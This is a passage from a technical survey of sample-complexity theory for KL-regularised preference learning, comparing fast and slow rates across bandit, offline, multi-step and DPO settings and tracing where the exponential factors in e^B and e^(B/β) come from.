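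The second term divided by the first is β/ε, the factor by which the fast rate reduces the number of samples needed. At ε = 0.002, ignoring constants, the slow rate requires 250,000·log N samples. The fast rate requires 5,000·log N at β = 0.1, which is 50 times fewer, and 25,000·log N at β = 0.02, which is 10 times fewer. At β = 0.002, both rates require the same number.

A large saving also requires a large dataset. To save a factor of s, the target accuracy must be ε = β/s, which takes s·log N/β² samples even at the fast rate. At β = 0.01, a tenfold saving requires 100,000·log N samples.

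Zhao and colleagues prove the same lower bound for comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. In their construction, the two rewards differ by less than 1/4, so a labeller picks the better response at most 56% of the time. The bound has no factor that grows exponentially with the reward range, so it doesn't settle whether the $e^B$ in their upper bound for comparisons is necessary.

The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about three million, although theorists describe them as matching. The lower-bound proof gives M/(2048βε) ratings in the fast regime, while the constants in the two-stage upper bound multiply to about 2,300·log N/(βε). The theorems establish how the required data grows with β and ε, but a developer can't use them to determine whether a particular dataset is large enough.

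### Regret with a fixed list of responses

Ji and colleagues locate the same crossover in regret. Their learner has a single prompt and K possible responses, with rewards between 0 and 1, and it runs a version of KL-UCB. To reduce the general bound's factor of K² to K, they estimate the average reward of each response separately. If a response has $n_a$ ratings so far, its bonus is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log(TK/p)}{n_a}},$$

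where p is the allowed probability of failure. This bonus depends on K only through a logarithm, whereas the general one has to cover errors anywhere in the reward class.

Ji and colleagues also have to account for the learner's random choices. In each round, the loss depends on the expected uncertainty of the response the policy will draw, while the data reduces the uncertainty of the response it actually drew. A standard inequality bounds the accumulated difference by about √T, which would be too large to preserve the logarithmic rate. They instead bound it by the square root of the total uncertainty, and that total is only of order K log T.

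Leaving out powers of log T and other logarithms, their upper and lower bounds give

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)\approx\begin{cases}\sqrt{KT} & \text{if } T\le K/\beta^2,\\[2pt] K/\beta & \text{if } T\ge K/\beta^2.\end{cases}$$

Regret grows as it would without regularisation for the first K/β² rounds, and only logarithmically after that. At T = K/β² both expressions equal K/β, which is an average loss of β per round, so the crossover is again at ε = β.

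| β | Threshold K/β² | With K = 10 | With K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100·K | 1,000 rounds | 100,000 rounds |
| 0.02 | 2,500·K | 25,000 rounds | 2.5 million rounds |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000·K | 10 million rounds | 1 billion rounds |

Counting every possible answer as a response makes these thresholds unusable for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already gives more than 10¹⁴ three-token answers. Realistic problems need a reward class that shares information between responses, and log N then replaces K.

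#### The remaining gap of log T

Above the threshold, the upper bound is of order (K/β)·log²T and the lower bound is of order (K/β)·log(β²T/K). One logarithm in the upper bound comes from adding up 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on as ratings accumulate. The extra one comes from the bonus, which has to be wide enough in all T rounds at once. Ji and colleagues conjecture that the gap exists mainly because they bound regret with high probability, and that analyzing expected regret might close it.

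One logarithm makes a large difference to when the proven fast rate becomes useful. The slow-rate bound for the same algorithm is of order √(KT log T) and holds at any β. With K = 10 and β = 0.1, the threshold is 1,000 rounds. Ignoring constants, after a million rounds the fast-rate upper bound is about 19,000 and the slow-rate bound is about 11,800, so the slow-rate bound is still the better guarantee. The fast-rate bound becomes the smaller of the two only after about 3.4 million rounds. The lower bound at a million rounds is about 690, so the algorithm may do much better than either guarantee.

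#### What makes these problems hard

For weak regularisation, Ji and colleagues adapt the usual construction for bandits without a penalty. One response has reward Δ and the others have reward 0, except that one of the others may have reward 2Δ. The learner tries at least one of these other responses no more than T/(K − 1) times on average. If Δ is about √(K/T), that is too few trials to tell whether its reward is 2Δ. A learner that misses the best response loses about Δ per round, or √(KT) in total. The proof needs at least nine responses and T below K/(β² log²K). For T between that value and the threshold, the lower bound is weaker by a factor of log K.

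This construction gives too little regret under strong regularisation, because the optimal policy then stays close to uniform. It gives the best response only about 1/K of the probability, so missing that response adds about Δ²/(βK) regret per round. Over T rounds the total is 1/β, which doesn't depend on K.

Ji and colleagues therefore make half of the responses uncertain, each with a reward of either 1/2 + Δ or 1/2 − Δ. If Δ is about √(K/t), the learner still can't classify a constant fraction of them after t rounds, and these mistakes together add about K/(βt) to the regret in round t. Summing this from round K/β² to round T gives (K/β)·log(β²T/K). The Δ that causes the most regret shrinks as t grows, but the rewards have to stay fixed, so they draw each uncertain reward from a continuous interval, which contains pairs of values at every relevant separation.

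#### Simulations

Ji and colleagues ran the algorithm for a million rounds with K = 4, a uniform reference policy and rewards of Δ, 2Δ, 0 and 0. They set the KL coefficient β to 0.2, 0.05, 0.01, 0.002 and zero. For each β, they tried many values of Δ and recorded the largest regret at each point in time. Without regularisation, regret grew as √T after the first 100 rounds. With regularisation, growth slowed over time, and it slowed more for larger β.

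The thresholds K/β² for the four positive coefficients are 100, 1,600, 40,000 and one million rounds. At β = 0.002 the predicted threshold is the last round of the simulation, so that curve can show only the start of the change. The order of the curves agrees with the theory. The authors report no fitted growth rates or measured thresholds, so the experiment is weak evidence about exactly where the crossover occurs.

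### Learning from a fixed dataset

In the offline version, the learner receives n ratings of responses drawn from the reference policy and can't request more. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* analyses this case for S prompts and A responses per prompt. Its algorithm does the reverse of KL-UCB and subtracts a penalty from the estimated reward of responses with few ratings. The difficulty also depends on the density-ratio coverage C, here the largest ratio between a response's probability under the optimal policy and under the reference policy. Up to logarithms, the best suboptimality any algorithm can guarantee is:

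| Number of ratings n | Best guaranteed suboptimality |
|---|---|
| Below SAC | Of constant order |
| From SAC to SAC/β² | √(SAC/n) |
| Above SAC/β² | SAC/(βn) |

Both formulas in the lower rows equal β when n = SAC/β². With 1,000 prompts, 10 responses per prompt and C = 5, this n is 5 million ratings at β = 0.1 and 125 million at β = 0.02.

The lower-bound proofs do not directly cover a narrow range of dataset sizes around the boundary. With at least 65 responses per prompt, the slow-rate lower bound holds up to SAC/(3456β² log A) ratings, and the fast-rate lower bound holds from SAC/(512β² log A) ratings. A learner with more data can always discard some of it, so a lower bound for a larger dataset also applies to a smaller one. The paper uses this fact to cover the range in between, where the best suboptimality is of order β up to logarithms.

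The theorems require at least three responses per prompt and limit how large C can be for a given β. Any β up to 1/(4 log C), which is 0.054 for C = 100, satisfies this limit. Some such limit is unavoidable because, with rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can't multiply any response's probability by more than $e^{1/\beta}$.

The slow-rate lower bound needed a new construction with several equally good responses. Earlier constructions had a single best response and gave a bound too small by a factor of √A.

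### Problems with several steps

*Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* extends the crossover to Markov decision processes, in which each action earns a reward and leads to a new state at random. The learner knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities. It has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action it asks about. A discount factor γ makes later rewards count less, and H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective number of steps. For K state–action pairs, the paper proves that

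$$\frac{KH^3}{\epsilon\,\max\{\epsilon,\beta\}}$$

simulated transitions are necessary and sufficient, up to logarithms, when ε is at most of order min{H, H²/β}. The upper bound also has a term of order KH, which does not depend on β. A simple method achieves the upper bound: it requests the same number of transitions for every pair, estimates the probabilities from their frequencies, and computes the optimal policy for the estimated process.

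An upper bound alone can be misleading about where the fast rate begins. The best previous guarantee was the smaller of KH³/ε² and KH⁵/(βε), which are equal at ε = β/H². For H = 40, a reader of that guarantee would have concluded that the fast rate begins at an accuracy 1,600 times stricter than it does.

The lower bound uses a hard problem with one decision between two options. Each option leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step until a random exit, with an exit probability of order 1/H. The learner has to detect the difference between the two exit probabilities, but with N samples of each option it can't detect one smaller than about 1/√(HN). Because the process returns to the same state about H times, a difference of that size changes an option's value by about √(H³/N). Putting this value gap into the log cosh formula gives both rates and the transition between them.

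The paper simulates this problem with H = 40 and four coefficients between 0.003 and 3. It varies N from 100 to 30 million samples per pair, tries 13 sizes of the hidden difference, and averages over 900 datasets for each point. The worst-case loss stays within a factor of 3.6 of the predicted curve, which is the smaller of √(H³/N) and H³/(βN). The loss falls as N^(−0.53) in the slow regime and N^(−1.01) in the fast regime, where the theory predicts exponents of −1/2 and −1 respectively.

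This is much better evidence for where the crossover occurs than the bandit simulation, although the fitted fast rate comes only from β = 3, a moderate coefficient in this problem, where values go up to 40. The predicted crossover, H³/β², is about 7,100 samples per pair at β = 3. At β = 0.03 it is 71 million, more than the largest sample size in the simulation.

At β = 3, the fast rate is visible from about 21,000 samples per pair. The theorem's burn-in for this problem is about 500 times larger, at about 11 million samples per pair for a 5% chance of failure. Typical problems are also far easier than the worst case. On randomly generated processes with H = 20 and β = 0.5, the measured loss is about 50,000 times smaller than H³/(βN).

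The factor H³ shouldn't be carried over to ordinary text generation. When a language model adds a token, the next state is the old text plus that token, so there are no transition probabilities to learn. The unknown is the reward, which this paper assumes the learner already has.

### How many samples the crossover takes

In all four settings the crossover is at the same accuracy, but the number of samples needed to get there differs:

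| Setting | Samples at ε = β |
|---|---|
| Reward class with covering number N | log N/β² |
| One prompt and K responses, online | K/β² |
| S prompts and A responses, offline | SAC/β² |
| K state–action pairs with a simulator | KH³/β² |

Poor coverage or a long horizon therefore increases the data needed but does not change the accuracy at which the KL penalty starts to help.

The first row is less certain than the others because it comes from a lower bound alone. The two-stage upper bound has a burn-in of D²·log N/β², which dominates until ε falls below β/D². When ε is between β/D² and β, this upper bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of up to D². In the hard problem of Zhao and colleagues, D² is of order M, so with 1,000 prompts the gap can reach a factor of about 1,000. The sharper results for finite lists have no burn-in, and the learner improves at the slow rate until the fast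 rate applies. This suggests that the burn-in reflects the two-stage method or its proof more than the difficulty of the problem. But none of these papers proves that a learner can avoid it for general reward classes.

### When the reference policy is already good enough

A large coefficient makes the fast rate available at looser accuracies, but it also reduces how much there is to learn. As the first section noted, the reference policy is always within B²/(8β) of optimal, so a guarantee with a larger ε is trivial. To derive this limit, let $\bar r$ be the reference policy's average reward on a prompt. Its suboptimality there is

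$$\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{(r-\bar r)/\beta}\big].$$

By Hoeffding's lemma, if a random quantity X has range B, then the logarithm of the average of $e^{s(X-\mathbb{E}X)}$ is at most s²B²/8 for any number s. Setting s = 1/β and multiplying by β gives the limit, B²/(8β).

The fast rate covers accuracies below β. Non-trivial accuracies are those below B²/(8β), so the fast rate covers all of them when β is at least B/√8, or about 0.35B. The next table caps the limit at the reward range B.

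| β | Reference policy's suboptimality is at most | Share of that range in which the fast rate applies |
|---|---|---|
| 10B | 0.0125B | All |
| B | 0.125B | All |
| 0.35B | 0.35B | All |
| 0.1B | B | The lowest 10% |
| 0.01B | B | The lowest 1% |
| 0.001B | B | The lowest 0.1% |

The fast rate is most useful at intermediate values of β. At β = B, it applies throughout, but no amount of preference data can improve the objective by more than an eighth of the reward range. At β = 0.01B, the possible improvement may be almost the whole reward range, but the slow rate applies until 99% of it has been achieved. At β = 0.1B, a user who wants ε = 0.01B needs a tenth as much data as the slow rate would require, and the reference policy may start far from that target.

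The limit also conflicts with the strong-regularisation lower bound of Ji and colleagues, which they state for arbitrarily large β. Suppose T = K. Always using the reference policy then has a regret of at most K/(8β), but their bound is of order (K/β)·log β², which is larger once β is big enough. Their construction needs a reward difference of √(K/t), which exceeds the maximum possible difference of 1 when t is below K. For β above 1, the sum over rounds should therefore start near K instead of K/β². The correction doesn't affect the bound for β below 1.

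In problems with several steps, the corresponding limit is H³/(8β), while the lower bound for strong regularisation holds only for accuracies up to order H²/β. The number of samples required for accuracies between those two values is still unknown.

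## Finding the source of an exponential factor

Two exponential factors with different causes appear in fast-rate bounds. The factor $e^B$ comes from learning rewards through comparisons. It doesn't involve β and disappears if labellers give numerical ratings. The factor $e^{B/\beta}$ comes from bounding how far a regularised optimal policy can move from the reference policy, and it can appear even with numerical ratings. With B = 1 and β = 0.1, $e^B$ is 2.7 and $e^{B/\beta}$ is 22,026.

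Papers that assume rewards between 0 and 1 turn $e^B$ into a constant, which order notation omits. This assumption is strong under the Bradley–Terry model, because it means a labeller prefers the best response to the worst at most 73% of the time.

### Why lopsided comparisons carry little information

A learner that sees only comparisons must infer how much better a response is from how often it wins. Suppose the reward gap between two responses is g and the better one wins with probability p. The slope of the Bradley–Terry curve is then p(1 − p), so a small error in p becomes an error 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large in g. This multiplier equals $e^g+2+e^{-g}$, which is 4 for equally good responses. If labellers prefer one response 99% of the time, the gap is log 99, or about 4.6, and the multiplier is about 101, close to $e^g=99$.

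Lopsided labels are also less noisy, which cancels part of this cost. With n comparisons, the standard error of the observed win rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by the slope gives a standard error of 1/√(n·p(1 − p)) for the gap. The number of comparisons needed therefore grows as $e^g$ when the gap is large:

| Reward gap | Probability that the better response wins | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 in the gap |
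|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 510 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 10,100 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 2.2 million |

In the last two rows, the learner needs to see about 100 upsets, meaning comparisons in which the labeller picks the worse response. An upset happens once in 100 comparisons at a gap of 4.6 and about once in 22,000 at a gap of 10.

A worst-case theorem must cover comparisons across the whole reward range, so B replaces g. This is the source of the $e^B$ in Zhao and colleagues' upper bound for comparisons. Ignoring the lower noise and just multiplying the error in p by $e^B$ gives a sample requirement that grows as $e^{2B}$.

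The B in this factor must be measured in Bradley–Terry units. Rescaling a fitted reward model to run from 0 to 1 doesn't reduce $e^B$, because it doesn't change how lopsided the labellers' choices are.

### Avoiding the factor by choosing better opponents

The exponential factor depends on the gap in quality between the two responses in a comparison, so a learner can reduce it by comparing responses of similar quality. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) build an algorithm on this idea in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*. They point out that many online methods draw one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. Once the current policy is much better than the reference, its response wins nearly every comparison, whether or not it is close to the best available.

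The SE-POPO algorithm runs in several intervals. Within each interval, a fixed policy called the sampler supplies the second response in every comparison. The learner supplies the first, collects a label, and refits its policy with the loss used in direct preference optimization (DPO) plus an exploration bonus. SE-POPO favours reward functions under which the policy would often beat the sampler, whereas earlier methods of this kind favour those under which a high reward is possible. At the end of the interval, the learned policy becomes the next sampler.

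Chen and colleagues first bound the shortfall in win probability against the sampler. Summed over T rounds, the bound is of order √(dT), up to logarithms and a term proportional to β, where d is the number of features in a linear model of preferences. It has no exponential factor because it has not yet been converted to reward. They then prove that if a response's reward exceeds that of the sampler's response by at most 1, its reward shortfall is at most 20B times its shortfall in win probability. Once the sampler is good enough to meet this condition, the conversion to reward adds no exponential factor.

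A poor sampler can still help the learner find a better one. Suppose the best response to a prompt has a reward 10 higher than the sampler's response, so it would win 99.995% of the time. Measuring that gap accurately would take millions of comparisons. But if the learner finds a response whose win probability is within 0.1 of the best one's, that response wins about 90% of the time or more, so its reward is at least 2.2 higher than that of the sampler's response. Chen and colleagues show that about B intervals are enough to produce a good sampler.

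The full algorithm needs on the order of

$$\frac{d\,B^7\log N}{\epsilon^2}$$

comparisons, up to logarithms. This is a slow rate, and it concerns expected reward without the KL penalty. To keep the penalty from distorting the result, the theorem makes β shrink faster than 1/√T. The coefficient then ends up below ε, where the previous section's lower bounds rule out a fast rate anyway.

Replacing $e^B$ with $B^7$ only helps when the reward range is large. At B = 4.6, $B^7$ is about 43,000, while $e^B$ is 99 and $e^{2B}$ is about 9,800. Ignoring constants and any other powers of B, $B^7$ drops below $e^{2B}$ when B reaches about 6.6 and below $e^B$ when B reaches about 21.5. The improvement matters for tasks such as questions with a single correct answer, where the labeller's preference is nearly certain. It doesn't show that SE-POPO needs less data when the best responses win 99% of the time.

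#### What the experiments show

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three iterations, using a reward model in place of human labellers. On held-out prompts, SE-POPO's responses won 73.3% of the time, compared with 73.0% for XPO, an earlier exploration method, and 72.4% for iterative DPO, which adds no exploration bonus. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a public benchmark that adjusts for response length, SE-POPO scored 40.1, XPO 38.2 and iterative DPO 36.1. The order agrees with the theory, but the differences are small and the results table has no error bars. The experiments also used a simplified objective that leaves out part of the bonus, because generating new responses during training was too slow.

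Their comparison of samplers tests the mechanism more directly. They trained one model on pairs drawn entirely from the previous iteration's policy, and another on pairs in which one response came from the initial policy. After two iterations, the models beat the initial policy at almost the same rate, 86.95% and 86.83%. But the first had an average reward of −3.35 and the second −4.09. The win rate against a weak opponent had nearly stopped distinguishing between them, as the flat part of the curve would predict. (The third-iteration rewards in the printed table contradict the paper's own text and seem to have been swapped.)

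#### Can a learner have the fast rate as well?

SE-POPO's slow-rate guarantee leaves open whether the $e^B$ in fast-rate bounds is necessary. It may be avoidable when β is small. Unless the reference policy heavily favours bad responses, the optimal policy then concentrates on responses whose rewards are within a few multiples of β of the best. Two responses drawn from a nearly optimal policy would therefore usually have similar rewards, and labels are informative when the reward gap is small. Turning this into a theorem would require showing that the learner can get near the optimum with few samples.

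Another way to avoid $e^B$ is to change the learner's objective. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies a general preference model, in which the learner estimates win probabilities directly, without assuming that a reward produces them. The objective is a game between two policies, each trying to beat the other subject to a KL penalty. Since the objective is in units of win probability, there is no sigmoid to invert. The regret grows as a power of log T, a fast rate without $e^B$. But the objective hardly distinguishes a policy that wins 99% of the time from one that wins 99.995%, even though the gap in Bradley–Terry reward between them is more than 5. The bound also contains an exponential in 1/β.

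*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) proves a fast regret bound in a similar game for any strongly convex regulariser, meaning any penalty with enough curvature. The fast rate therefore doesn't depend on the exact formula that the KL penalty gives for the optimal policy.

### How the density ratio produces e^(B/β)

That formula is the source of the other exponential factor. Let f be any reward function with values between 0 and B, and let $\pi_f$ be its regularised optimal policy. Then

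$$\frac{\pi_f(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}=\frac{e^{f(x,y)/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{f(x,y')/\beta}\big]}.$$

The numerator lies between 1 and $e^{B/\beta}$. The denominator is an average of such terms, so it lies in the same range, and the ratio is between $e^{-B/\beta}$ and $e^{B/\beta}$. Wu and colleagues state this as a lemma for B = 1. Without a KL penalty no such limit exists, because an optimal policy can give a response zero probability.

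Two policies that are optimal for different reward functions can move away from the reference policy in opposite directions, so the ratio between them can be as large as $e^{2B/\beta}$.

These limits hold for every reference policy, so they are often very loose. In the first section's three-response example at β = 0.1, the lemma guarantees only that the optimal policy gives the good response at most 22,026 times its reference probability. The actual ratio is 9.8, and it can't exceed 10 because the response starts at 10%. A proof that uses the actual ratio replaces the exponential with a coverage coefficient, which can also be large.

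### Greedy sampling and what it costs

Online algorithms such as KL-UCB add a bonus to uncertain responses so that the learner doesn't neglect them. Wu and colleagues prove that the learner can do without the bonus. In each round of their algorithm, the learner draws one response from its current policy and one from the reference policy, and collects a label. It then fits preferences or rewards by maximum likelihood and moves to the policy that would be optimal if the estimates were exact. This method, called greedy sampling, avoids confidence bounds, which are impractical to compute for large models.

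The proof begins with the inequality from the second section, which bounds the loss by 1/β times the squared reward error under some policy $\pi_f$. The learner has no data from $\pi_f$, but the lemma limits how much more likely $\pi_f$ can make any response than the reference policy does. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, switching from $\pi_f$ to the reference policy therefore multiplies the error by at most $e^{1/\beta}$ for each response in a comparison.

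For a fixed dataset under the Bradley–Terry model, Wu and colleagues show that the greedy policy is ε-optimal with

$$\frac{6}{\beta}\,e^{1+2/\beta}\,\frac{C\log(N/p)}{\epsilon}$$

comparisons, where C measures how well the data covers pairs from the reference policy and is 1 at best. The exponential $e^{2/\beta}$ comes from the two density ratios. The remaining factor of e is probably $e^B$, since B = 1 here. The next table uses C = 1, log(N/p) = 10 and ε = 0.01.

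| β | $e^{2/\beta}$ | Comparisons required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 120,000 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 1.8 million |
| 0.2 | 22,026 | 1.8 billion |
| 0.1 | 485 million | 79 trillion |

The rate in ε is fast in every row, but once β falls to 0.2 the bound requires more labels than any labelling budget could cover. A wider reward range raises both exponentials. If the same argument holds for B = 4.6, then at β = 1 the combined factor rises from $e^3$, about 20, to $99^3$, about 970,000.

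The corresponding bound for general preferences avoids $e^B$ but has a term with $e^{8/\beta}$. Even at β = 1, it is about 800 times the Bradley–Terry bound.

For online learning, Wu and colleagues state a regret bound of order $e^{1/\beta}\,d(T)\log(NT/p)$, where d(T) is the eluder dimension for comparisons. The theorem is about growth with T, and the proof sketch omits some of the dependence on β, so $e^{1/\beta}$ may understate the full factor. They attribute the exponential factor to dropping optimism and leave open whether the factor is necessary.

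#### Simulations at a large coefficient

Wu and colleagues compared greedy sampling with optimistic methods on synthetic problems with six possible responses and randomly drawn prompts. All the methods accumulated regret at similar rates under both preference models, though greedy sampling did slightly worse over time.

The simulations set β to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as the theory assumes, no response can become more than 2.7 times as likely as under the reference policy, or less than 0.37 times as likely. The reference policy is within 0.125 of optimal on the KL-regularised objective. The results support the claim that greedy sampling works under strong regularisation, but they can't show whether it becomes exponentially less efficient as β falls. A test at β = 0.1 would be much more informative.

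#### Trading the eluder dimension for an exponential

Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, make fuller use of the density ratio. Their learner receives a numerical rating of one response per round and always uses the optimal policy for its current least-squares estimate. They prove a regret bound of order

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta}\,\log T\,\log\frac{NT}{p},$$

which doesn't contain the eluder dimension.

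Each of the learner's past policies is optimal for some reward function, so it gives any response at least $e^{-2/\beta}$ times the probability that $\pi_f$ does. The squared error under $\pi_f$ is therefore at most $e^{2/\beta}$ times the average squared error under the past policies. Since the squared errors summed over past rounds stay below roughly $\log(NT/p)$, the squared error under $\pi_f$ in round $t$ is at most about $e^{2/\beta}\log(NT/p)/t$. Summing this over the $T$ rounds adds a factor of about $\log T$.

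The greedy bound has $e^{2/\beta}\log T$ where the KL-UCB bound has d(T). For rewards linear in d features, d(T) is of order d·log T, so, ignoring constants, the greedy bound is smaller when β is above 2/log d. This threshold is 0.43 for 100 features and 0.14 for a million. Wang and colleagues also conclude, in general terms, that greedy sampling has the better guarantee under strong regularisation but loses that advantage to optimism as regularisation weakens.

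This matters most for neural reward models, whose eluder dimension may be so large that the KL-UCB bound is useless. The greedy bound still depends on β. With three million rounds, 1,000 candidate reward functions and a 5% chance of failure, and ignoring constants, the greedy bound is about 40,000 at β = 0.5. This is informative because the reference policy's regret could be as high as 750,000. At β = 0.2, the bound is about 41 million, which is uninformative because always answering from the reference policy would give a regret of at most 1.9 million.

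#### A case where greedy sampling really gets stuck

A small example shows that greedy sampling can incur an exponential factor, so the exponential in the upper bound may not just reflect a weak proof.

Suppose a prompt has two responses that the reference policy gives equally often. The better one gets a rating of 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The worse one has an average rating of 0.4, which the learner has already estimated accurately. If the learner's first rating of the better response is 0, which happens one time in ten, it estimates that response's reward as 0 and tries it again with probability $1/(1+e^{0.4/\beta})$ per round.

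| β | Average number of rounds before the next try |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 56 |
| 0.05 | 3,000 |
| 0.02 | 485 million |

In the meantime, the learner loses about 0.5 per round, so at β = 0.02 one unlucky rating would lead to a total loss of about 1.5 million over three million rounds. The loss still grows exponentially in 1/β, though the exponent is 0.4/β, smaller than the 2/β in the theorem.

KL-UCB does not have this problem. After a single rating, its bonus is still large enough to put the better response ahead, so the learner soon tries it again. Zhao and colleagues' regret bound for KL-UCB accordingly depends on β only through 1/β and logarithms. Since both algorithms solve the same problem, the exponential factor comes from greedy sampling and not from the KL-regularised objective.

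The preference algorithm of Wu and colleagues is also safer in this example, because it draws half of its responses from the reference policy, so the neglected response keeps being sampled. But Chen and colleagues criticise this practice for producing lopsided comparisons. Drawing a response from the reference policy protects against neglect when β is small, but it wastes labels when the reward range is large, an effect that is hidden by assuming B = 1.

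### Removing the exponential with pessimism

The same contrast appears when the learner has a fixed dataset. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, study problems with H steps, S states and A actions per state, where each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. Q-learning keeps an estimate, Q, of the total future value of each action in each state, and updates it one observed transition at a time. Their first algorithm, KLQ, changes only how the value of a state is computed from its action estimates. In place of the largest estimate it uses

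$$V(s)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}\big],$$

the best regularised value if the estimates were right. The second algorithm, KLPQ, also subtracts a penalty from each update, which shrinks as one over the square root of the number of visits. It never lets an estimate fall from its previous value. Up to logarithms, the two algorithms need

$$\frac{e^{H(H+1)/\beta}\,H^8SAC}{\beta\,\epsilon}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{H^7SAC}{\beta\,\epsilon}$$

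transitions respectively, where C is the density-ratio coverage of the optimal policy.

The exponent H(H + 1)/β comes from applying the density-ratio lemma once per step. With L steps left, values range from 0 to L, so two optimal policies can differ by a factor of $e^{2L/\beta}$ at that step. Multiplying these factors for L = 1 up to H gives $e^{H(H+1)/\beta}$. With one step, the product is $e^{2/\beta}$, as in the bound of Wang and colleagues. With five steps and β = 1, the product is about 10 trillion.

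Treating a whole sequence of actions as a single choice would avoid much of this growth. This is possible for a language model because the tokens it generates fully determine the next state. With a total reward between 0 and H, the factor would be $e^{2H/\beta}$, or about 22,000 for the same five steps.

#### Why the direction of the error matters

The formula for V is much more sensitive to overestimates than to underestimates. In the three-response example at β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the poor response a probability of 0.0003. Underestimating that response's reward by 1 lowers the computed value by only 0.00003. Overestimating it by 1 raises the value by 0.19, about 7,000 times as much, because the response then seems as good as the best one.

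V is a convex function of the action estimates, and its slope is given by the policy's probabilities. If every estimate is too low, the error in V is at most the average error under the true optimal policy, and the coverage assumption guarantees data for the actions that policy takes. If some estimates are too high, the error instead depends on the learned policy, which favours the overestimated actions. Hao and colleagues then have to use the density ratio to return to an average under the optimal policy, both when they propagate errors to earlier steps and when they convert the final errors into suboptimality.

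KLPQ's penalty keeps all the estimates below the true values with high probability, so neither conversion needs the density ratio. KL-UCB takes the opposite approach, optimism, and its overestimates relate the error to the policy that collects the data.

Pessimism isn't always needed to avoid an exponential. Hao and colleagues mention a result for single-step zero-sum games that avoids one by using the symmetry between the two players instead. A reader who finds an exponential in 1/β should therefore look for another algorithm or proof for the same problem.

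#### Raising β until the factor disappears

A user could instead control KLQ's factor by choosing β in proportion to H². Hao and colleagues warn that this changes the objective as well as the bound. Stronger regularisation moves the optimal policy closer to the reference policy, which may then reach the desired accuracy without any data.

A β large enough to make the exponential factor small also limits how much learning can improve the objective. The total reward over H steps has a range of H, so by Hoeffding's lemma the reference policy is within H²/(8β) of optimal. Reducing the factor $e^{H(H+1)/\beta}$ to e requires β = H(H + 1), and the reference policy is then within 0.125 of optimal for any H. With ten steps, β would be 110, and learning could improve the objective by at most 1.25% of the maximum total reward. Similarly, for greedy sampling in a single step, keeping $e^{2B/\beta}$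 to at most $e^2$ requires β ≥ B, so learning can improve the objective by at most an eighth of the reward range.

### What direct preference methods carry

DPO fits the policy to comparisons without training a separate reward model, but its loss uses the same sigmoid as reward-model training. The sigmoid's input is β times a difference in log-probability ratios, which equals the reward gap at the optimum. Lopsided comparisons are therefore no more informative in DPO than in reward-model training.

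Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare DPO with standard RLHF on n fixed comparisons. They assume that rewards are linear in $d_R$ features and that the logarithms of policy probabilities are linear in $d_P$ features, up to normalisation. They measure suboptimality in reward alone, so both bounds include β times the KL divergence between the reward-maximising policy and the reference policy. The remaining terms, up to logarithms, are

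$$\text{RLHF: }\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\qquad\qquad\text{DPO: }\frac{d_P}{\beta n}.$$

The DPO term has the fast rate in n but grows as 1/β. With 1,000 features of each kind and a million comparisons, the RLHF term is 0.032. The DPO term is 0.01 at β = 0.1, 0.1 at β = 0.01, and 1, the whole reward range, at β = 0.001. If both dimensions equal d, the terms cross at n = d/β², where both equal β, as in the previous section.

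The comparison doesn't establish that DPO learns faster than RLHF from large datasets. Nika and colleagues present the slow rate for RLHF as tight, but for a fixed β and the regularised objective, the quadratic argument in the second section should also give standard RLHF a term of order $d_R/(\beta n)$, given adequate coverage. DPO also loses its fast rate when the user wants reward alone. Lowering β shrinks the KL term but increases the DPO term, so Nika and colleagues recommend a β of order √($d_P$/n), which gives DPO the slow rate of √($d_P$/n).

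These formulas contain no explicit exponential, but they hide constants. With rewards between 0 and 1, any factor of $e^B$ would be small enough to be included in those constants. The formulas show how DPO's bound depends on 1/β, but not that it would stay moderate with a wide reward range.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) introduces XPO, which adds an optimism bonus to DPO's loss to encourage exploration of responses with little data. The paper describes XPO as the first online exploration algorithm for RLHF that is both practical and provably sample-efficient for general function classes. According to Chen and colleagues, its sample complexity still grows exponentially with the reward range, and the XPO paper conjectured that this might be unavoidable. At small β, greedy sampling needs many samples because it neglects some responses. Optimism can prevent that neglect, but XPO's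 bonus still favors high estimated reward, and its analysis has to recover that reward from the flat part of the sigmoid.

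## Estimating how well the reference policy covers the optimal one

A bound with no explicit $e^{B/\beta}$ factor can still grow exponentially as β falls if it contains a coverage coefficient that depends on β. The bound for KLPQ grows as C/(βε), and the density-ratio coverage C, the largest value of $\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, rises as β falls. In the three-response example, C is 2.0 at β = 1 and 9.8 at β = 0.1, and by the density-ratio lemma it can be as large as $e^{B/\beta}$. To evaluate such a bound, a reader has to estimate C for the model in question.

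### Covering one policy or every policy

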